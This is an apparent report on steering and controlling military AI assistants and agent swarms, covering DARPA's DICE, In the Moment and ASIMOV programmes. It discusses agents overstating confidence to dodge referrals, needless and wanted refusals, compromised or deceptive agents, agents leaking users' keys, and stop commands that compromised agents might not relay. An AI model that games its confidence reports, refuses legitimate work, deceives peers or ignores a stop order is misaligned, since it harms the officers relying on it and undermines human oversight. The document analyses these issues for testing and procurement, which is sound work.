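Activation steering alters a model's activations while it runs, so it normally requires an open-weight model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the activations at each layer are long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. To build a role vector for a logistics planner, engineers put the same questions and answers through the model twice, once with a text that assigns the role and once without. They record the activations at a chosen layer both times, subtract one set from the other and average the differences:

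v = average of (activations with the role − activations without it)

While the assistant works, the software adds a weighted copy of this vector to the current activations, h, at the same layer:

h' = h + a·v

An example with two activations instead of thousands shows what the weight a does. If the average activations are (3, 1) with the role and (1, 2) without it, then v = (2, −1). If the model has stopped following its role and its activations are back at (1, 2), a weight of 0.5 moves them to (2, 1.5), halfway to the role, and a weight of 1 moves them to (3, 1). A weight of 5 moves them to (11, −3), which is far from anything the model produces in normal use, and the output may well be nonsense.

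Adding the role vector takes almost no computing. Most of the effort goes into finding a layer and a weight that work, and repeating that search for each role and each model. DARPA suggests two refinements to DICE bidders. One is to split the role vector into a few main components, which are easier to control than the whole. The other is to transfer vectors from one model to another with only a few examples, based on the hypothesis that capable models represent common concepts in similar ways. DARPA presents all this as an illustration for bidders to improve on, and people writing requirements should not assume that either refinement works.

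*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that early optimism about steering vectors has faded because their effect varies with the concept, prompt template, dataset and layer, and can weaken after ordinary changes to the inputs. This judgement is based partly on *Steering off Course* (2025), in which Da Silva and colleagues tried three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Many of the models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

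One possible cause of this unreliability is the way engineers build the vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares vectors built from seven kinds of training prompt and tests them all on prompts of one standard format. The training prompts differ in whether they contain an explicit instruction, five worked examples or the final answer. Braun and colleagues (2025) had also compared seven kinds of prompt in an earlier paper. They found that vectors from every kind pushed behaviour in the intended direction on average, but often had the opposite effect on individual inputs. No kind of prompt was clearly the best.

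That result affects how a buyer should word a test. Suppose 100 of 200 trial plans avoid the southern road before steering and 140 do so afterwards. The steering may have corrected 40 plans and spoiled none, or corrected 70 and spoiled 30. The average is the same, but in the second case steering puts 30 convoys on a road they would otherwise have avoided. Testers should run each problem with and without steering and report the spoiled plans separately. They should also count changes to parts of the plan that the order did not cover.

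In *AxBench* (2025), Wu and colleagues compared activation steering with other ways of making two of Google's open-weight Gemma models bring a given concept into their answers. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Introducing a concept is simpler than staying in a military role, so the ranking might not carry over. But a supplier who proposes activation steering for the headquarters ought to show that it improves results beyond what a well-written instruction achieves on the same model.

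There are still reasons to pursue steering vectors. They take up no space in the context, and an enemy who can only insert text cannot delete them, although hostile text can still push the activations the other way. Engineers may also learn to spot a bad vector before anyone depends on it. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* tests the hypothesis that a vector's reliability depends on how clearly the model's activations separate examples with the behaviour from examples without it. One measure is whether the individual differences in activations point the same way as their average. Another compares the gap between the two groups with the spread within each. If such measures predict reliability well, a team could reject a weak vector in minutes and run trials only on the promising ones.

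### Knowing when to ask

In AI Forge's challenge on "verifiable steerability", DARPA asks for more than obedience, because a model that follows every instruction will also follow mistaken ones. It wants models that provide evidence of their own uncertainty, recognise the limits of their competence and stop to ask a person when the stakes are high. It wants this ability within the model, through fine-tuning, work on internal representations or built-in uncertainty estimates, because it regards guardrails around the model as brittle. As with the other challenges, the buyer has to supply the metric, and can start by separating how well the model recognises its uncertainty from how well it acts on it.

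Testers usually assess this knowledge by measuring calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the plans it rates as 80% likely to work do work. Testers group several hundred plans by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with its success rate. They cannot assume that generative models are well calibrated, because these models often invent missing information when they should wait for it or ask, as DARPA observes in the DICE announcement.

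Even a well-calibrated assistant is of limited use if it never refers a doubtful plan to the officer. Testers can score these referrals, called deferral, by comparing the errors they prevent with the number that were unnecessary. The table below is an invented example with 1,000 routing decisions, of which the assistant would get 100 wrong without deferral. The officer is assumed to correct every error in the decisions referred to them.

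| The assistant refers decisions when its confidence is | Referrals | Errors avoided | Needless referrals | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 50% | 50 | 30 | 20 | 70 |
| below 70% | 110 | 54 | 56 | 46 |
| below 90% | 240 | 80 | 160 | 20 |

The best threshold depends on how much harm an error does compared with a needless referral. If a wrong route does as much harm as ten needless referrals, the 90% threshold is best, with a total harm of 20 × 10 + 160 = 360, against 516 and 720 for the other two. If an error does only twice as much harm as a needless referral, the 70% threshold is best, with 148 against 160 and 200. In general, a calibrated assistant should refer a decision when its confidence is below L / (L + c), where L is the harm from an error and c is the harm from a needless referral. The threshold is 91% when L is ten times c, and 99% when L is a hundred times c.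 A tester can therefore check AI Forge's phrase "when stakes are high" by measuring whether the assistant asks more readily about a convoy of ammunition than about a delivery of tents.

The example generously assumes that the officer catches every error. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), a formal study of agents whose user cannot observe how likely they are to succeed, explores letting the agent hand a task to a trusted human or a better model, and likewise assumes that whoever takes over always chooses the best action. If the officer caught only three errors in four, referrals at the 90% threshold would avoid 60 errors instead of 80, and after 160 needless referrals the officer might well catch fewer. A deferral test should therefore include real officers with a realistic workload.

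A fixed threshold can also lead an agent to overstate its confidence during training. If developers reward it for finishing plans without help, it can get more reward by reporting 91% when the true figure is 85%. Testers should check for overconfidence in reports just above the threshold, where a small overstatement avoids the most referrals.

### In the Moment and the choices of individual medics

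Deferral can be scored only if someone can tell afterwards which decisions were wrong. In battlefield triage, experienced medics may disagree about whom to treat first, and nothing that happens later shows who was right. DARPA's In the Moment programme wanted algorithms that could make such decisions with no human in the loop, and it proposed to judge trust by whether a professional would hand the decision over. DARPA (2023) split the work so that the builders did not evaluate their own algorithms. Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology were to characterise human decision-makers, Kitware and Parallax were to build algorithms that resembled them, and CACI was to run the evaluation.

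The researchers described each person by a set of decision-maker attributes. In their 2024 dataset, Hu and colleagues used six, which they drew from earlier literature and from interviews with triage experts:

- protocol focus, the tendency to stick to the rules even when an exception seems sensible;
- fairness, treating people alike whatever their group, identity or past actions;
- risk aversion, a preference for outcomes that vary less, even at some cost to the average;
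- continuing care, staying with current patients when new ones arrive;
- moral desert, favouring patients who have behaved better;
- utilitarianism, seeking the greatest benefit for the group.

Coverage was uneven, with 21 scenarios for utilitarianism and only three for protocol focus. *ALIGN* (2025) demonstrates steering by attribute with a scenario in which a thief and the person who tried to stop him are both hurt, the thief more seriously. Without a target, the model chooses to treat the thief first because of his injuries. With a target of high moral desert, the same model chooses the other person first, citing greater "moral merit".

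Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, found a single number too crude to represent each attribute. For example, a medic who generally tries to save as many people as possible will not do so in every case. Alignment scores based on single numbers clustered between 0.3 and 0.5, even for AI decisions that the team had written to match perfectly. The team therefore gave each person a series of forced choices and turned the answers into a probability distribution, which records how strong the person's tendency is and how much the choices vary. They scored alignment by comparing this distribution with the AI's using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

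Kitware's first alignment method, used in the 2024 experiment, simply described the attribute in the prompt and asked the model to choose. In the later method, described in Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the model no longer chooses. It rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, guided by a few worked examples, and a program then uses simple arithmetic to pick the option closest to the target. If the target for moral desert is 0.8 and the model rates two options at 0.3 and 0.9, the program picks the second. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) points out that the ratings can be computed once and reused for any target. The method is also useful to requirements writers because an auditor can inspect the ratings and the arithmetic separately, which is impossible when a model goes straight from prompt to decision.

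In their first evaluation, with 32 medics, nurses, paramedics and emergency physicians, Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between alignment and trust for either attribute they tested, the wish to save the most lives or concern for survivors' quality of life. They had asked about 12 questions per attribute, although their analysis suggested that an accurate profile needed 30 to 50. In the next study, they made the scenarios clearer by adding a standard injury score for each patient. Alignment then predicted both trust and willingness to delegate for saving lives, but not consistently for quality of life. When the team rescored the same data with a new calibration method, the link appeared for both attributes. Because they developed the method after seeing the weak result, the quality-of-life link needs confirmation with new participants.

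Larger claims come from *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, an undated presentation by McVay, de Visser and colleagues on the evaluation team. It reports results from 64 military medical personnel and a new set of four attributes: focus on a patient's merit, focus on a patient's affiliation with one's own unit, personal safety, and whether to search for more casualties or stay with the current ones. The aligned AI matched its targets significantly better than the baseline on all four. When participants had to choose between the two AIs, they delegated to the aligned one 85% of the time.

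The 85% figure equals the second-phase target in DARPA's table of metrics, although the text beside the table gives 80%. The first-phase target was 60%. The comparison is narrow because the baseline algorithm has no knowledge of the attributes. The result shows that medics prefer an AI that decides somewhat as they do to one that does not, but not that they would hand 85% of their decisions to a machine. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) could give that impression, because it describes the target as the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI.

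The link between alignment and trust was also weak. McVay and colleagues report correlations of 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several together, so alignment accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in how much medics trusted different sets of decisions. DARPA had aimed for 0.3 in the first phase and 0.5 in the second, but it used a different statistic, the intraclass correlation, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

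*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that, even with shared values, a person is justified in handing every decision to an agent only if they are willing to defer completely to its beliefs about the facts. An AI with the same priorities as a medic could still misjudge which casualty will survive the next hour. Some human attributes are also bad targets for alignment. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order in which the wounded are treated, so an algorithm that copied a medic's preference for his own unit could break the law. A specification that calls for alignment with trusted personnel has to state which of their habits the system must not learn.

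### ASIMOV and the difficulty of the test

Limits of that kind need a standard that does not depend on any one person's preferences. DARPA's ASIMOV programme aims to provide a way to measure systems against such a standard. DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values*, which shares the programme's full name, describes the goal as a common language for testers to assess how ethically difficult a scenario is and how well an autonomous system behaves in it. The research teams are to build software that generates many versions of a scenario with increasing difficulty. For a supply convoy, the easiest version might have an empty road, and later versions could add a crowd of civilians, then a wounded stranger, then an order that leaves no time to help.

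Grading scenarios by difficulty prevents a misleading average. Suppose system A follows the rules in 98% of easy scenarios and 60% of hard ones, while system B follows them in 95% and 85%. On a test with nine easy scenarios for every hard one, A scores 94.2% and B scores 94.0%. A buyer who saw only the totals would choose A, even though it breaks the rules in hard scenarios more than twice as often as B.

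In *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, Keller compares the intended ASIMOV framework to technology readiness levels, the scale agencies use to describe how mature an invention is. The comparison fits the programme's ambition. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts in December 2024 for a two-phase, 24-month programme, and by the agency's own description, success would only lay the foundation for defining a benchmark. One obstacle is the number of alternatives a system has to weigh. Peggy Wu, a research scientist at the defence company RTX, told The New Republic that doubt in a machine is more like probability, and that the computation "explodes" quickly once the machine considers what else it might have done. Buyers cannot yet cite an ASIMOV grade in a contract, but they can apply the same principle by requiring separate results for easy and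 hard cases.

### Refusals, needless and wanted

A model may also fail to follow an instruction by refusing it. Developers train commercial models to avoid helping with violence and weapons, but military users have legitimate reasons to ask about both. An intelligence officer might ask how many rounds an enemy battery could fire before its next resupply, or a medic might ask how a nerve agent affects breathing. If the task is lawful, the user has authority and the system was bought for that purpose, a refusal is a steering failure like any other, and testers can count it.

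The count should distinguish open refusals from deflections, in which the model offers general remarks instead of an answer. Deflections are more dangerous, because a hurried reader may take them for the best answer available. Judges who know the subject have to classify the responses, since an automatic search for phrases such as "I can't help with that" will miss most deflections. Each request should appear in several wordings, because one alarming word can determine whether the model answers.

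Testers need to measure both how often a model refuses legitimate requests and how often it complies with requests it ought to decline, such as an order to fire on a marked ambulance or to plan a reprisal against a village. Suppose the test set contains 300 legitimate requests, and the model answers 240, refuses 45 and deflects 15. Its rate of needless refusal, counting deflections, is 60 in 300, or 20%. The supplier then fine-tunes the model, and the rate drops to 2%. If the original model complied with 5 of 100 improper requests and the fine-tuned one complies with 40, the supplier has removed wanted refusals along with needless ones. This would be revealed only if the contract set limits on both rates.

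Opponents of built-in refusals argue that a model is badly placed to judge requests because it has only a few lines of text to go on, without the legal advice, the intelligence or the identity of the person asking. The same question about a nerve agent could come from a medic or someone planning a murder. They would leave decisions about who may ask for what to access controls and the chain of command. The argument is strong for requests for information, where a commander has other ways to restrict use. It is weaker for agents that act. Soldiers have a duty to disobey manifestly unlawful orders, and an agent that carries out any order removes a check that commanders have relied on. An enemy may also have forged the order. DARPA's DICE allows for some caution here. It accepts agents that abstain from suspicious interactions that would draw them out of their role, although it prefers agents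 that can stay in role without abstaining.

The commander and the legal adviser should decide which requests are legitimate and approve both sets before testing begins. The supplier's usage limits may be narrower, and the buyer has to settle any conflict in the contract. When the fielded assistant declines a task, it should state the refusal plainly, give the reason and pass the request to a named person. A mistaken refusal then takes the headquarters about as much time and effort to handle as a needless referral, and testers can record it in the same table.

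## Keeping large groups of agents on their mission

An officer can steer one planning assistant by talking to it. But if every depot, convoy and road has its own agent, 500 in all, the officer cannot brief them one by one when a road closes. Some agents will also be out of contact, and a few may be passing on false reports. Through its DICE programme, DARPA is trying to make such a group reorganise itself while still pursuing the mission the officer set.

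DICE has produced no results yet. DARPA issued the call in June 2026, and a July amendment changed only the rules on cybersecurity certificates. Bidding closed on 25 August. DARPA's entry on the federal grants site, archived in September, lists no winner, and no award had become public by 2 December. For budgeting purposes, the 36 months of work start on 1 February 2027.

### The case against a central coordinator

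DARPA's main objections to a central planner are that an enemy can disable or corrupt it, that it becomes overloaded and that it reacts late. It becomes overloaded partly because a standard language model compares every piece of text in its context with every other piece, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A planner that processes reports from 500 agents therefore reaches a limit long before an agent that processes reports from five neighbours. DARPA also objects that generative models tend to invent missing information, but agents that coordinate as equals will have the same weakness.

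Agents in a "decentralised" DICE group may still elect leaders, form temporary hierarchies and share norms fixed in advance, as long as there is no permanent central authority. DARPA's *DICE Q&A* (2026) rules out any method that needs a central store of the full, up-to-date map of which agents can reach which others. A DICE group could therefore look centrally planned at any given moment, and the difference would appear only when its leader failed.

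### An adaptor on every agent

DARPA wants to attach software called a local adaptor to each agent. The adaptor negotiates with other agents over who does what, and it keeps its own agent to the resulting role. DARPA compares this design with the internet, where simple local rules produce reliable global behaviour. The comparison is slightly optimistic, because an agent can misunderstand what it receives, while a router forwards data without interpreting it.

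The agents may come from different suppliers and run on different models, open-weight or closed. The models stay fixed, but agents can learn through memory that the adaptor controls. The adaptor cannot steer the activations of closed models, so DARPA suggests using incentives for them. For example, an agent that fails to make a promised delivery might lose standing and win fewer tasks later. DARPA's rationale is that models that reason better respond better to rewards and penalties, though such models may also be better at keeping their standing without doing the work.

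Each research team must build both halves of the adaptor, while a separate test organisation supplies the agents and the simulated world. This separation is useful to a future buyer because a headquarters would also attach the adaptor to models someone else had made.

### Dividing a mission by auction

DARPA illustrates coordination with an auction. The officer gives the mission to the agents within reach. An agent that can't do any of the work forwards the mission, while an agent that can do part of it bids for that part and broadcasts the rest as still open. Once the remainder is small enough, a single agent can volunteer for all of it. Each bid can include a cost, and the group agrees on the combination of bids it prefers, such as the one with the lowest total cost.

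Suppose the mission is to resupply four units by morning. The northern depot's agent bids to supply two of them with nine hours of driving and announces that two remain. The eastern depot's agent bids to supply those two with 11 hours of driving. A more distant depot's agent bids to supply all four with 30. The group accepts the northern and eastern bids because together they require only 20 hours. If the eastern convoy later breaks down, the group auctions only its two deliveries again, and the northern convoy continues as planned.

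DARPA acknowledges that a naive version of this auction needs several rounds of messages. The auction also depends on accurate bids. If twenty equally capable agents make random errors in their estimates, the lowest bid will usually come from one that underestimated the task, so a group that always accepts the lowest bid will tend to run late. An enemy who controls one agent can exploit the same rule by bidding low to deliver the field hospital's fuel and then never delivering it.

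Bidders may propose other approaches. DARPA's other examples include multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error how to work together, and elected leader agents that split the mission among subordinates.

### Agreement when some agents lie

In a Byzantine failure, an agent behaves arbitrarily or deceptively, whereas in a benign failure it breaks down and goes silent. For example, a depot's agent might tell the northern convoy that it has plenty of fuel and the eastern convoy that it has none. The honest agents then have contradictory information about the fuel and may settle on conflicting plans.

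A classical result in computer science is that n agents can be sure of reaching agreement despite f Byzantine ones only if n is at least 3f + 1. Since f agents might never answer, the group has to be able to decide after n − f replies. But the silent agents may be honest ones with broken links, in which case all f liars are among those who replied. The n − 2f honest replies must outnumber the f lies, so n must be greater than 3f. Ten agents can therefore tolerate three liars, and 100 can tolerate 33. Digital signatures can relax this limit if message delays have a known maximum, but nobody can guarantee such a maximum under jamming.

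Honest agents can agree and still be wrong. If they all run on one model and misread the same map, they will agree on a bad route. A mix of models should help if they make different mistakes. The formula also treats f as fixed, but a compromised agent may send messages that corrupt its neighbours. DARPA cites research in which the compromise of one agent spread through a whole system.

DARPA therefore wants a distributed reputation system, in which agents work out which others to isolate, whatever made them unreliable. However, an agent that behaves well for days earns trust that an enemy can exploit with one well-timed false message. DARPA requires bidders to address such strategically timed failures. Its AI Forge programme also treats the defence of multi-agent systems as a research challenge but sets no threshold, so the DICE figures are the closest to a measurable target.

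### The targets by phase

DARPA calls the figures below notional and expects the test organisation to refine them for each use case.

| Target | Phase 1: decentralisation (9 months) | Phase 2: robustness (15 months) | Phase 3: scale (12 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 500 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Messages in a mission | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1 million |
| Failed or compromised agents | 20%, benign | 20%, Byzantine | 33%, type not stated |
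| Messages needed to recover, for N agents | O(N²) | O(N log N) | O(N) |
| Role coherence, in inference steps | 1,000 | 1,000 under attack | 10,000 under attack |

The mission budget works out to ten messages per agent in every phase. Missions get bigger because they involve more agents, but the average agent has no more to discuss.

O(N²) means the number of messages grows no faster than the square of the number of agents. At 500 agents, N² is 250,000, so a recovery that took N² messages would need fifty times the 5,000 allowed for the entire mission. When a bidder asked about the apparent contradiction, DARPA explained that one figure counts the messages needed to recover from a disturbance and the other counts all messages in a mission. But recovery happens during a mission, so its messages should be part of the total. The Phase 1 figures are consistent only if the method needs a small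 fraction of N². At 1%, for example, recovery would take 2,500 messages, or half the allowance. In Phase 2, N log N is about 61,000 (with logarithms to base 2), still more than the 50,000 allowed. The recovery figure fits easily within the mission total only in Phase 3, where it is 100,000 out of a million.

A buyer could not copy these recovery targets into a contract, because O(N) describes growth without setting an actual number. Testers would have to run the system at several sizes to check that growth. If the number of agents doubles from 250 to 500, the number of messages should roughly double under O(N) and quadruple under O(N²). The contract would also need a maximum, such as 20,000 messages at 5,000 agents.

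The 33% target is just below the limit set by the classical formula. A group of 100,000 agents can tolerate at most 33,333 Byzantine members, and 33% is 33,000. It is unclear from DARPA's table whether the target refers to Byzantine failures, but if it does, the margin is 333 agents.

Even that margin depends on each agent being able to weigh reports from the whole group. If recovery takes only O(N) messages, the average agent hears from just a few others. Suppose the agents make decisions in random groups of ten, each of which can tolerate three compromised members. If 33% of all agents are compromised, about 43% of these groups will contain four or more, compared with 12% of groups if 20% are compromised. Sparse communication and high tolerance of deception are therefore hard to achieve together, unless the reputation system has already excluded most of the compromised agents.

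Phase 3 adds another difficulty because agents will be able to create other agents. If a compromised agent could create voting members at will, compromised members would soon exceed any percentage the design could tolerate. The design therefore has to control which agents may join, as well as deal with those that have misbehaved.

### How long an agent keeps its role

Role coherence determines how far ahead the group can plan. DARPA wants the control half of the adaptor to guarantee to the coordination half that an agent will stay in role for a set number of steps, such as 1,000. If a convoy's agent needs 200 steps to plan and supervise one delivery, the group should assign it at most five deliveries before somebody checks it or renews its role. Conversely, if the convoy will be out of contact for ten deliveries, the control half has to guarantee 2,000 steps.

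DARPA attaches no probability to its figure of 10,000 steps. If a buyer wants a 95% chance that an agent stays in role throughout, and each step carries the same independent chance of a lapse, p, then (1 − p)^10,000 = 0.95, which gives p ≈ 0.0000051, or about one lapse in 195,000 steps. A rate of one lapse in 10,000 steps would leave only 37% of agents in role at the end. Even at the stricter rate, about 5,000 of 100,000 agents would lapse at some point, and the group would have to cope with them as well as those the enemy had compromised.

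Real lapses are unlikely to be independent of one another. An agent's output becomes part of what it reads next, so a small departure can grow. But a good controller might correct the agent before it does any harm. A requirement should state whether a lapse counts if the adaptor corrects it within, say, five steps.

To measure coherence, DARPA proposes splitting an agent's error into two parts. Bias is the difference between the agent's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their own average when it repeats the task. The incoherence ratio is the share of the error that comes from variance:

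incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the correct fuel reserve at a depot is 10,000 litres. The table shows three agents that each repeat the calculation many times.

| Reserve chosen, in thousands of litres | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 in half the runs, 10 in the other half | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 8 in half the runs, 12 in the other half | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

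The agent that always chooses 8 has a perfect ratio of zero, although it is wrong every time. An agent that consistently served the enemy would also score zero. Reducing the error can even make the ratio worse. If engineers corrected the bias of the agent in the middle row so that it chose 9 or 11, its error would fall from 2 to 1, but its incoherence would rise from 0.5 to 1. A buyer should therefore limit the total error first, then use the ratio to find out what kind of error remains.

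The ratio also conflicts with DARPA's aim that agents retain "cognitive agility", the ability to come up with varied and original plans. DARPA intends to detect any loss of agility through the mission success rate. A resupply mission may have a dozen good solutions, and if testers compare the agent with a single reference answer, they will count useful variety as incoherence. They could avoid this by scoring only what the role requires, such as staying off the forbidden bridge. DARPA also suggests measuring how closely an agent's activations match its role vector, and asks bidders to work out how the measures relate.

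The ratio comes from *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study of single models that examined whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, generally with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were no more coherent or somewhat less so.

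These results suggest that making a model bigger will not be enough to keep it in its role for 10,000 steps. They do not show that long reasoning causes incoherence, since a confused model may take longer to reason. The models date from 2025, and the tests involved no assigned roles, other agents or attackers. DARPA still cites the paper as evidence that multi-agent systems struggle when a task needs more specialised agents and more steps. The results support the claim about steps but provide no evidence about the number of agents.

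Hägele and colleagues also tested averaging several attempts by o4-mini at the same question as a remedy. Variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, up to the 32 they tried. An agent could likewise draft a convoy schedule 32 times and combine the drafts before sending it, but it could not do this once the convoys had left. The researchers consider the method impractical for actions that nobody can undo.

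### The evidence for self-organising groups

DARPA bases its confidence in self-organisation mainly on three earlier experiments. In AgentNet, by Yang and colleagues (2025), decentralised agents outperformed scripted workflows. Chen and colleagues (2024) used agreement methods inspired by blockchains to make groups more robust against malicious members, and reported results on a general-knowledge exam. Piatti and colleagues (2024) had agents draw on a shared resource and found that cooperation emerged under suitable rules. DARPA notes that such experiments have involved fewer than 50 agents and simple missions. It asks for at least ten times as many agents in Phase 1 and at least 2,000 times as many in Phase 3.

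Soha's Vietnamese-language report *200 AI được đưa vào thế giới ảo, không cần giao tiếp* describes SwarmWorld, an MIT experiment that put 200 agents on a simulated map without a manager or assigned roles. Some agents came to explore widely while others stayed near the machines to build and maintain them, and they changed roles as needs changed. In one version, the researchers banned all messages, but agents could still copy and improve the machines that others had left behind.

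DARPA's message count would record coordination of this kind as zero. A DICE bidder raised the problem, and DARPA answered that teams using such methods should propose and justify their own unit of interaction. The changing roles also complicate drift detection. If a depot's agent starts managing a nearby road because the road's own agent has failed, a detector that compares behavior only with the original assignment will report a fault.

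DARPA uses Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to show what happens without control. DARPA's slides summarise 14 days of data from early 2026, with more than 100,000 agents and 800,000 posts. A measure of drift fell from 0.526 to 0.488 over the first three days, and some agents revealed their users' access keys. DARPA concludes that an isolated group of agents evolving without outside control will drift from its intended goals.

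Moltbook is weak evidence for this, partly because it was not isolated from human influence. On the same slide, DARPA reports that researchers used a 44-hour shutdown to classify the active agents, and found that 15.3% were autonomous and 54.8% were under human influence. The measure of drift, which DARPA does not define there, fell by 0.020, 0.012 and 0.006 on successive days, so the change was slowing. The agents also hardly talked to one another, and 56.4% of posts drew no interaction. Agents dividing up a military mission would have far more contact, and could drift faster or correct one another better.

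### When a central coordinator does better

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using the same tools and matched computing budgets. In centralised teams, an orchestrator directed the other agents and checked their work. In decentralised teams, all agents debated one another until they reached a consensus. The table shows how the average score changed relative to a single agent on four of the six sets of tasks.

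| Task | Central coordinator | Decentralised group |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Finding information on the web | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Common business tasks | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Planning in a crafting game | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The central coordinator did better only on financial analysis, where agents could investigate different sources in parallel. In the crafting game, each step depended on the one before, and every kind of team did much worse than a single agent. In one centralised team, one agent looked up a recipe, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and only the third did necessary work. A resupply mission combines both kinds of task. Agents can check the stocks at twenty depots in parallel, but the order in which convoys cross a narrow road has to be planned as a whole. A headquarters should therefore also test a single agent before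 it chooses between two kinds of team.

Central coordination had a clearer advantage in containing errors. Error amplification, an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures caused, reached 17.2 when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results, compared with 4.4 under a coordinator. The share of failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses a simple model to explain the benefit of checking. It assumes that agents make independent errors and that a single undetected error spoils the result. Suppose ten agents each have a 2% chance of error. Without checks, the chance of a wrong result is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18%, about nine times the rate of one agent. If a coordinator catches three errors in four, each agent's effective error rate falls to 0.5% and the chance of a wrong result to 4.9%. The advantage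 shrinks if the coordinator runs on the same model as the agents and shares their blind spots, and it disappears if an enemy controls the coordinator. The calculation doesn't require a central checker, so agents in a DICE group could get much of the benefit by reviewing one another's work.

Kim and colleagues describe other ways teams of agents fail. They cite Cemri and colleagues, who identified 14 failure modes in multi-agent systems, and a finding that agents' pictures of the world overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions. In the headquarters, for example, a convoy's agent could still treat the road as open after the route agent has closed it. In Kim and colleagues' own data, adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Models have improved since, so single agents probably pass that threshold on more kinds of task now.

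Their experiments don't settle the argument for DICE, because no enemy interfered and no coordinator was lost. DARPA wants decentralised groups mainly because they can survive such events, and it might accept somewhat lower scores in calm conditions in return. The department also buys orchestration software. In August, NODA AI (2026) announced a $100 million contract for software that coordinates mixed autonomous systems.

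### Three experiments and a series of contests

DARPA plans three kinds of experiment. Scalability experiments measure how often the group succeeds as missions require more agents and messages. Adaptability experiments measure how long the group takes to regain its original success rate after some agents are made to fail, become compromised or go rogue. Resilience experiments measure how many inference steps individual agents stay in role for when given misleading or conflicting information.

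In Phase 1, the teams compete against a centrally orchestrated system that the test organisation builds from existing tools. If work starts in February 2027, the comparison will take place that September. The test organisation gives the teams this baseline two months beforehand and may keep improving it until the evaluation. This is sensible because beating an outdated or badly tuned planner would prove little.

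After that, DARPA drops the central baseline and has the teams play against one another. Phase 2 has three rounds of contests, followed by a play-off in about December 2028 that decides which teams continue. Phase 3 has a public leaderboard and a closed final in about December 2029. The final uses missions that the teams have not seen before, which makes it harder for them to tune their systems to the test.

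DARPA says that Phase 1 will concentrate on benign conditions and Phase 2 on attacks, so the central planner will have left the competition by the time the programme turns to the conditions in which DARPA expects central planning to fail. DICE could therefore meet its own goals without showing that a decentralised group of 5,000 agents withstands deception better than a well-defended central planner with a backup. A buyer choosing between the two would need to run that comparison separately.

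Opponents in a contest look for weaknesses that a fixed test would miss. But contests rank teams against each other, and the best of five teams may still be unfit for use. A team can also win by exploiting a flaw that only its rivals have. For procurement, the success rates and recovery times from each match will be more useful than knowing who won.

### What the tests leave out

All of this will happen in simulation. DARPA's *DICE* programme page excludes the development and deployment of autonomous systems in the real world. The simulation does not need realistic physics, and simple probabilities may decide who wins a fight. This is a reasonable way to run 100,000 agents at an affordable cost, and it suits a programme about planning. But a successful group will not have dealt with muddy roads, worn-out radios or drivers who ignore their instructions. Unreliable communications are within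 scope, but attacks on the network itself are not a focus.

The adaptability experiment will also simulate the enemy, by instructing some agents to behave as failed, compromised or rogue. Testers will know which 20% of the agents have these instructions, so they can score how many the group identifies. But an instructed agent behaves the way its model portrays a saboteur, and may be clumsier than a real attacker or hold back from doing damage. A system that detects 95% of these agents could still miss a compromised agent that behaves normally until an attack. The separate tests of role coherence do include hostile inputs, but DARPA limits these to manipulating what the agent reads.

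Any assurance from DICE will be statistical. DARPA does not require the same starting conditions to lead to the same outcome, and it takes "controlled" to mean keeping roles and mission alignment within certain bounds. That is realistic for language models, but testing is slow when each trial involves the whole group. Demonstrating 99% success at 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a failure, as it did for the stop command. If one full-scale mission took six hours to simulate, running 299 in succession would take about 75 days. DARPA expects evaluations to last hours or days, so its largest tests will probably support much weaker claims. Testers could run many more trials with smaller groups, but they would have to show that the results hold at full size.

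The most important omission for controllability is that none of DARPA's notional metrics measures how quickly an officer could stop the agents or change their orders. DARPA promises a group that remains under human control, yet it wants the group to work without continuous human intervention once the user has assigned the mission. With 100,000 agents, no central authority and some members out of contact, a stop command would have to spread from neighbour to neighbour, and compromised agents might not pass it on. A buyer would need to require a given share of agents to stop within a set time, and test this with the same 20% or 33% of agents compromised.

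Current practice is far more cautious. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the command's leader, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that all the work of the command's agents had a human in the loop. Each team of agents checks in with a human team every day. The command decides task by task what the agents may do alone, and gives them more freedom as they prove reliable.

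## Withstanding deliberate attack

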